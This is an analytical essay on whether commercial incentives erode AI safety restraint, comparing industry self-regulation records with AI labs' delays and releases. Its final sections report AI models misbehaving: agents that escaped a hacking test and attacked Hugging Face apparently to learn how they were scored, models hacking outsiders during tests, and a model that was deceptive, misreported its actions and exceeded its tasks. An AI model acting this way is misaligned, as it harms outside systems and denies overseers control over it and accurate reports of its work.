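California's law makes voluntary safety promises legally binding. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, but cannot order it to wait. Because the developer writes the framework, it can comply by promising little and keeping its word. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification.

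The same law includes part of what the current and former AI employees asked for in their 2024 letter. Large developers must set up an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and they may not punish anyone for raising the alarm whose job involves serious risks. These rules may be more useful than the fines, because the people most likely to know about a reckless decision work for the company that made it.

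New York can also fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the release example, the owners gained $4.1 billion by not waiting, so a fine would have to be thousands of times larger to outweigh that gain. The risk to a company's reputation may deter it more than the fine.

European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so the Commission could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026. The limit would rise to more than $1 billion the following year because revenue has grown so fast. Even a fine that large would not outweigh the gain in the example, but losing the European market might.

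The European Commission had not used these powers against a frontier developer by early December 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, then reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research. They may be right, in which case the act would not apply while a company is finding out how dangerous a model is, only once the company sells it.

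### The withdrawal order of June 2026

The most forceful intervention so far came from the American government. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model related to Mythos, for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports, rather than a law about AI safety, to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July.

That same month, an executive order had set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but OpenAI still limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now need permission in practice.

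The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier company within days, even one whose founders hold most of the votes. No trustee, shareholder or evaluator has done anything similar. Export controls were useful because they let officials act quickly, and courts have little power to review those officials' decisions.

But it is hard to judge whether quick action on secret grounds is restraint. The government has not published a test that a model must pass, so companies cannot plan their safety work around one. By early November, according to The Information, the government was refusing to release information about its framework. The administration that ordered the withdrawal had also punished Anthropic a few months earlier for limiting military use of its models. An official with this much discretion could hold back a dangerous model, favour a competitor, or approve something risky because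 the armed forces wanted it.

### Rules in place of grant conditions

Biologists in the 1970s followed their safety rules partly because the NIH could withdraw their grants. AI companies don't need grants, so governments have to find something else the companies need. The obvious candidate is access to a large market, which both the EU and the American export authorities can take away.

Laws have an advantage over grant conditions, which did not bind privately funded laboratories. California's law applies to a large developer whether its money comes from a venture fund, the stock market or its own profits.

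In other respects the biologists faced firmer rules. The NIH set their precautions, whereas the state laws let each AI company choose its own. This is partly because biologists knew how to build a safer laboratory, while a legislature that tried to specify a safe AI system might require the wrong things. The audits in Illinois may show whether companies keep their promises, but an auditor can do little if the promises are weak.

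The NIH's rules also applied to the experiment, before anyone had a product to sell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. If AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, as METR found at Anthropic, more of the danger will arise inside companies before any release. SB 53 covers some of this danger by requiring large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The evaluators can see the rest, but no law yet requires a company to stop when the evaluators find something wrong.

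## Voluntary restraint and safety in other industries

Premise 5 is that industry has a poor record of voluntary restraint. AI companies have a record of only a few years, but chemical companies, nuclear operators and DNA suppliers have regulated themselves for much longer. Their failures count against commercial funding in particular only if public bodies do better at similar work. Researchers have compared public and private owners of power plants, hospitals and waterworks, and studied what happened to safety when investors bought reactors and nursing homes.

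### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most people did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. The American chemical association introduced its code, Responsible Care, at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

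The chemical industry's Responsible Care code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each decided by how much, and a scheme to save office paper could count. Members also graded their own progress. In the code's first decade, the industry association expelled nobody for falling short, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of penalties, since it limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking an agreement.

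In a 2000 study, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories have to file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what was normal for its size and type of product. Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. Once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They therefore found no sign that membership made companies better, though the study does not prove that it made them worse. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, and after 1990 only the companies outside the programme improved faster than before.

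In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses three weaknesses of self-regulation programmes. Dirty companies may join to hide among clean ones (adverse selection), members may promise improvements and not make them (moral hazard), and non-members may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. Companies choose whether to join, so a simple comparison can confuse the programme's effect with the kind of company it attracts. To separate the two, the researchers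 used facts that made a company more likely to join but should not otherwise have affected its plants' pollution, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated from a sample of 2,963 plants that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of 69%. This estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators led companies to join but did not itself prevent accidents. That may be wrong if companies responded to the pressure by replacing old equipment. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only about a fifth as large.

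It makes commercial sense that accidents fell while pollution did not. An explosion stops production, injures staff and gets into the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm neighbours, a little at a time. The companies seem to have restrained themselves most where they would have borne much of the harm themselves, as premise 1 implies.

In 2005 the American Chemistry Council made outside audits compulsory for its members, and its *Responsible Care Overview* still presents them as independent evidence of members' safety. If self-grading had been the main problem, the audits should have helped. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna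 (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants.

The auditors may have had too little to enforce. According to Quality Digest, 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002 because the law had come to require more. Audits of AI companies could disappoint for the same reason if the safety frameworks they check require little.

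### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. Well-run utilities therefore had a strong financial interest in how the worst-run ones trained their staff.

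INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, spend days watching people work at a plant and then grade the plant. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives learn them at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses the plant endangers. The industry's own insurer also uses the grades in setting premiums.

Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that its management was at fault, and the top executives soon left.

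King and Lenox report that Rees thought the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They say he gave three reasons why it did better than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program: fewer companies took part, government regulation reduced economic competition between them, and INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC an assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Wolak and Taylor, who compare the regulation of nuclear and financial risk, also credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives.

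INPO's own effect is hard to measure because every operator belonged, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. But INPO's history bears on premise 3. Most of its members were profit-seeking companies with shareholders, and they submitted to outside inspection. They had little to fear from rivals, however, because they sold electricity as local monopolies at prices that state officials approved, and they could usually recover the cost of safety work from their customers. An AI company that spends six months on safety cannot count on its customers to wait or pay more.

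### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address, which showed how little some suppliers checked their orders. In 2009 five large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to compare every order with a database of dangerous genes and to check who was buying. Some large suppliers had favoured a cheaper check by computer alone, but the consortium chose to have experts review suspicious matches. Its members said they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

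No American law required any of this, and the government's 2010 guidance was voluntary. Screening adds expense and delay because an expert has to examine each flagged order. As DNA gets cheaper, that expense becomes a larger share of the price, and a supplier that doesn't screen can undercut those that do. Judged by what they gave up, the consortium's members were showing restraint, though they were also protecting a young industry from the scandal that a single misused order could cause.

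In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system with the FBI's knowledge. They ordered fragments of the 1918 flu virus, which killed about 50 million people, and disguised them with simple tricks such as attaching harmless DNA. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent what they ordered. A skilled virologist could have used the fragments to rebuild the virus, though the researchers did not. The orders came from a genuine biosecurity organisation, which may have reassured some suppliers, but the organisation had no laboratory where it could use the DNA.

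The suppliers may have been sincere about screening, since each saw only its own orders, and a fragment that is harmless alone is easy to miss. But the companies had gone fourteen years without a public test of this kind, so no one, including the companies, knew how well their screening worked. A customer turned down by one supplier can also try another, so a single careless company can undo much of the others' work.

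In 2024 the American government tried to give careful DNA suppliers an advantage. Under a new framework, scientists with federal grants would have to buy their DNA from companies that screened. The NIH had also used grant conditions in 1976, but the new framework used them to influence commercial suppliers through their customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

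### Facial recognition and the police

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon barred the police from using its facial-recognition software, Rekognition, for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police departments until Congress passed a law regulating it. Researchers had found that commercial systems made more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with white men, and some of Amazon's employees and shareholders had been protesting sales to the police since 2018.

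In 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth about £54 million for a system to match faces and fingerprints for the police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to search seized images for things such as weapons, a use that may fall outside the ban. Microsoft kept its limit, and in 2024 it barred American police departments from using OpenAI's models for facial recognition on its cloud service. Five years after the three announcements, Congress had not passed the law that Microsoft wanted.

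The limits probably changed little for people whose faces the police wanted to identify. Departments could buy from NEC, Clearview AI and other specialists, and Clearview said it would keep supplying them. The three large companies also gave up little. Facial recognition reportedly earned IBM hardly anything, Microsoft said it had no police departments as customers for the technology, and Amazon had only a few publicly known ones. A specialist such as Clearview would have had to give up most of its business to do the same.

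### When companies hold back

The four programmes differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Would one company's failure hurt the others? | Could a regulator punish it? | Companies taking part | Who could see whether they complied? | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, severely | Yes, by closing the plant | Every reactor operator | Inspectors and other chief executives | High, but mostly passed on to customers |
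| Responsible Care | Yes | Only for breaking the law | 130 to 160 in the 1990s | Mainly the company itself until 2005 | Largely up to each company |
| DNA screening | Yes | Hardly | The largest suppliers, but not all | Nobody, without a test order | Moderate, and rising relative to the price |
| Facial-recognition limits | Slightly | No | Three of many | Outsiders, when contracts became public | Low |

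A shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a self-regulation programme, but the programme may not reduce harm, because companies can recover their reputation without changing what they do. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical company did more damage to others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. The companies had thus protected their shared reputation, but studies of their pollution found either no benefit or an increase.

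According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes can rely on a threat from government or campaign groups, have clear and impartial checks on compliance, and have forums in which members can revise the rules. INPO had all of these, and its members could pass on the cost. Four cases are too few to show which condition mattered most, but the failed audits of the chemical industry suggest that checks achieve little unless the rules are demanding.

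Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a disaster caused by one would hurt them all. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see some of what the companies do. But holding back costs an AI company far more than screening cost the DNA suppliers, and its rivals gain when it delays. American regulators also have no settled power to stop an unsafe model the way the NRC can shut down an unsafe reactor.

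### Valuable technologies left unused

Restraint can last even when it means giving up large economic benefits. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three case studies by AI Impacts, including one on geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. No country has deployed it, and climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research.

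Nuclear power is another example. Italy banned it, and Korzekwa estimates that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, are a third. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

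In all three cases it was mostly scientists, ethics boards, regulators and the public who stopped or slowed the work. Korzekwa thinks a company that defied them would have risked its existence. Regulators had reason to be cautious because they are blamed more for harm than for delay. These norms can also weaken. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published an article on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

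Korzekwa mainly doubts whether any company was strongly tempted. Much of the value of cooler weather or cleaner air goes to people who would not pay for it, and Pfizer might not have sold many more doses by finishing a month earlier. An AI developer, by contrast, can charge for a better model as soon as it releases one. The three cases also show that too much caution can do harm, since coal smoke and COVID-19 killed people while safer alternatives went unused.

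### Reactors sold to investors

Sales of existing nuclear plants are a better test of whether the kind of owner affects safety than the history of voluntary programmes, which cannot settle the question. When a plant is sold, the owner changes but the technology stays the same. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities transferred about half the country's reactors to independent companies. Utilities could charge customers for their approved costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

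*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared safety changes at reactors that changed hands with those at other reactors over the same years. This controls for national trends and fixed differences between the two groups, but assumes that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. The transferred reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced over 40 billion more kilowatt-hours a year.

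Hausman suggests that the new owners had a strong financial reason to run their plants well. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a great deal of profit each day it is out of service. Under the old rules, a utility had less to gain from avoiding an outage.

The improvement is uncertain because unsafe events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales did not do the damage that policymakers had feared.

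Small incidents are also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe, and the Price-Anderson Act limits owners' liability for one. Hausman adds that the result depends on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. If the regulator lacked that power, an owner might lose nothing by running a faulty reactor until it broke down. An owner about to close a plant also has less reason to repair it.

### Nursing homes bought by private equity

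Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that such funds bought between 2000 and 2017, using records of 4.2 million short-stay patients. The homes admitted healthier patients after a purchase, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make the new owners look better than they were. That comparison showed deaths rising by only about 2%.

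To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used patients' tendency to choose a nursing home near where they live. They compared patients who lived closer to a home owned by private equity with similar patients who lived closer to another one. By this comparison, going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11%, or roughly 1.7 extra deaths per hundred patients.

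Other changes at the homes make the result more believable. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' official quality ratings fell. Interest payments more than tripled. The distance method accounts well for differences between patients. It accounts less well for the possibility that funds chose homes that were about to get worse anyway, but Gupta and colleagues saw no sign of a decline before the purchases.

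The findings are mixed. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, and two studies that found private equity homes did as well as others or better during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another study they cite found that private equity increased nursing staff where homes faced strong local competition and reduced it where they did not. That fits Tsoy's model, in which competition improves everyday quality.

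All the homes in the main study were run for profit, including those that no fund bought, so the 11% is the effect of one kind of commercial owner compared with others. This suggests that the type of investor matters. The contrast with the reactors also makes sense because a fault can cost a reactor's owner weeks of revenue, while a home that neglects a patient may lose very little. Government programmes supply about three quarters of a typical home's revenue, and families respond weakly, if at all, to published quality ratings.

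### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Listed companies also face pressure to meet stock-market analysts' profit forecasts, because their share price usually drops when they fall short. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury records at American workplaces with their owners' financial results. Companies that narrowly beat forecasts, for example by reporting $1.01 a share when analysts expected $1.00, had more injuries than companies that reported 90 cents or $1.20. The difference is roughly 12%, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Says Managers May Compromise Safety Due to Earnings Expectations*.

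Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in optional spending. Their evidence is a correlation, so something else might explain it. An ordinary boom, for example, also brings longer hours and more accidents, but it would often take a company well past its forecast. Injuries were highest at companies that only just beat their forecasts, which is harder to explain unless some managers cut spending or push staff harder to reach them.

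The people hurt in these cases were the companies' own employees, whose injuries cost their employers money and work. Managers under the same pressure would have even less reason to protect people outside the company. An AI company's managers could postpone spending on safety tests until the next quarter.

### Public bodies under the same rules

No common register of accidents covers both university and industrial laboratories, and most of the available figures are rough estimates, so they cannot support the common claim that university laboratories have many more accidents. Public agencies have left better accident records than either universities or companies.

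*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws. The clean air data cover about 4,100 power plants and hospitals between 2000 and 2011. The drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities between 2010 and 2013, nearly nine in ten of them public. The comparisons are adjusted for differences such as size, location and local poverty.

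| Type of violation | Excess among public bodies |
|---|---|
| Clean air, any breach | 9% |
| Clean air, serious or persistent breach | 20% |
| Drinking water, health standards | 14% |
| Drinking water, testing and reporting | 29% |

The last row may be the best indicator of management, since a utility can inherit dirty water from its source but is responsible for its own tests. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the clean-air law were also about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. Officials seemed slightly less likely to take formal action against public drinking water utilities, but the difference could have been due to chance.

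Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers find it harder than private ones to raise money for compliance, because they need politicians to approve higher prices or taxes. Public managers also have less to fear from breaking the rules. A fine on a city's water utility takes money from the people the regulator is meant to protect, and the regulator cannot close a town's only waterworks. Some agencies can also get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that would have breached the Endangered Species Act, then won an exemption from Congress.

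These are correlations too. Public hospitals may serve poorer patients or occupy older buildings, and the study could not fully account for such differences. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility covered by the clean-air law, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study still gives critics of commercial funding no reason to expect public owners to comply better. A government AI laboratory might be especially hard to regulate, because the regulator would have to punish another part of the same government, perhaps over a project the president wanted finished.

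## What AI companies have delayed, withheld and released

AI companies have held back models several times since 2019. If commercial funders gain from speed and bear only part of the harm, as premise 1 states, we would expect such cases to be brief, to cost the companies little money, and to end when a rival gets ahead. If premise 5 is right, we would also expect companies to have dropped or broken many of their safety promises.

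### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only a small version. That version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

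Many academics objected that nobody could check OpenAI's claims without the model, and that secrecy would leave universities unable to study the most advanced systems. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. The academics had an interest of their own, because they wanted to use the model, and they were not the more cautious side here, although Premise 2 suggests they would be.

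OpenAI could not have kept the model to itself for much longer. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

OpenAI lost goodwill when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It was still a non-profit when it made that decision, and it set up its for-profit subsidiary a month later. In 2020 it began to earn money from withholding a model, by keeping its next one, GPT-3, on its own computers and selling access to it. OpenAI said this would make misuse easier to stop and help pay for research.

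### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, which could talk about almost any subject, but Google did not let the public try it. Two of the engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release a successor called LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused and had said the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

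Google also had commercial reasons to wait. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that invented facts could damage a reputation worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI had much less to lose. Westinghouse and General Electric had hesitated over nuclear power for similar reasons.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red" and were looking for ways to shorten their safety reviews. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that some staff who tested Bard had asked managers not to launch it.

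Google held back from releasing a chatbot for nearly three years while no rival had a popular one, then launched one within four months of ChatGPT's success. It was a profit-seeking company with much the same shareholders throughout. This is some of the best evidence against premise 3, because competition changed while the type of funding did not. The test is imperfect because ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted a chatbot, which raised the profit Google could expect from releasing one.

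Google's caution also did not keep the technology from the public. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI. The company has since faced lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, as Strauss, Moure and colleagues note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. It set out AI safety levels, much like the P1 to P4 levels that the NIH had set for genetic engineering. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

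Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It would test a model every three months, and also each time the model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware, grew fourfold. The warning threshold was meant to be low enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a model passed the threshold just after one test, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, which would leave a 1.5-fold margin. Once a test showed that a model had passed the threshold, Anthropic would stop training until it had the safeguards for the next level.

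Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, an unusual promise for a company with investors. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

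Over the next two years Anthropic weakened the policy. It doubled the time between routine tests to six months. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it also added a footnote in 2024 that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, the month it first applied level 3 safeguards, it decided that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

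### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0. The new version separates the safety measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its level 3 safeguards, from those it thinks the whole industry should take, such as protecting models against theft by powerful states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In most other situations, Anthropic promises openness instead of a pause. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and grades itself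 against those goals.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

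In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Better models were available before longer experiments finished. The US government had also lost interest in AI safety, and the strictest security standard the company might need was impossible to meet without the government's help.

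Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model that was too dangerous, and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They criticised Anthropic for letting people believe the old promise was firmer than it was. They also pointed out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

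On reflection, they preferred the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought the company should say so rather than leave in place a promise it would not honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive pause. This is a good argument for changing the policy, but it also supports the critics of commercial funding, because it assumes that a company may misjudge its own models when the right answer would cost it money.

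Anthropic says the old promise spurred it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the promise never led to a pause. A company gives up little by promising to hold back until it has to keep the promise, and Anthropic withdrew this one before the higher levels could require a pause. It said in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones carried on, had not yet arisen. The withdrawal is fairly strong evidence for premise 5.

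Anthropic had not simply put revenue first. Three days after it published version 3.0, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products because it would not drop its limits on military use. In April Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Its managers now make that decision without a published rule they can be held to.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in important software. In its technical report on the model, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large increase in capabilities. Version 3.0 had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, so the decision seems to have come from managers' judgement rather than a rule in the safety framework.

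Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair that software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction reasonable in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

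The restriction cost Anthropic sales to everyone except its partners. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to security groups. But it charged partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they put into the model and $125 per million the model produced, five times the price of its standard Opus models. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for a company that will soon sell a similar one.

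Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but sends risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in April Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to block some harmless requests.

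Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Penn said the timing was due to greater confidence in the safeguards. Both the planned share sale and this confidence may have affected the timing, and an outsider cannot tell how much longer Anthropic would have waited without the sale. The government ordered both models withdrawn three days after the release.

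### OpenAI's escaped agents and its cancelled model

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a company test of their hacking ability and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. MacRumors (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating on a message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

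OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked outsiders during tests. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. If California wins, OpenAI will bear some of the harm it caused, as the liability argument against premise 1 requires. But withholding a product would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models.

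OpenAI became more careful after July. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a frontier company delaying a model because of its hacking ability.

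The slowdown was short. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it reached the critical level. Selected organisations got access first and paying customers within days, but only a small group of trusted testers could use the most powerful hacking features. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with the restricted release of Mythos. Anthropic's example may have made staged releases normal, as the company had hoped, but the stages had shortened from weeks to days.

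Later that month OpenAI temporarily stopped training its best models on tasks that use external tools. Then on 28 September it said it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. The model also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

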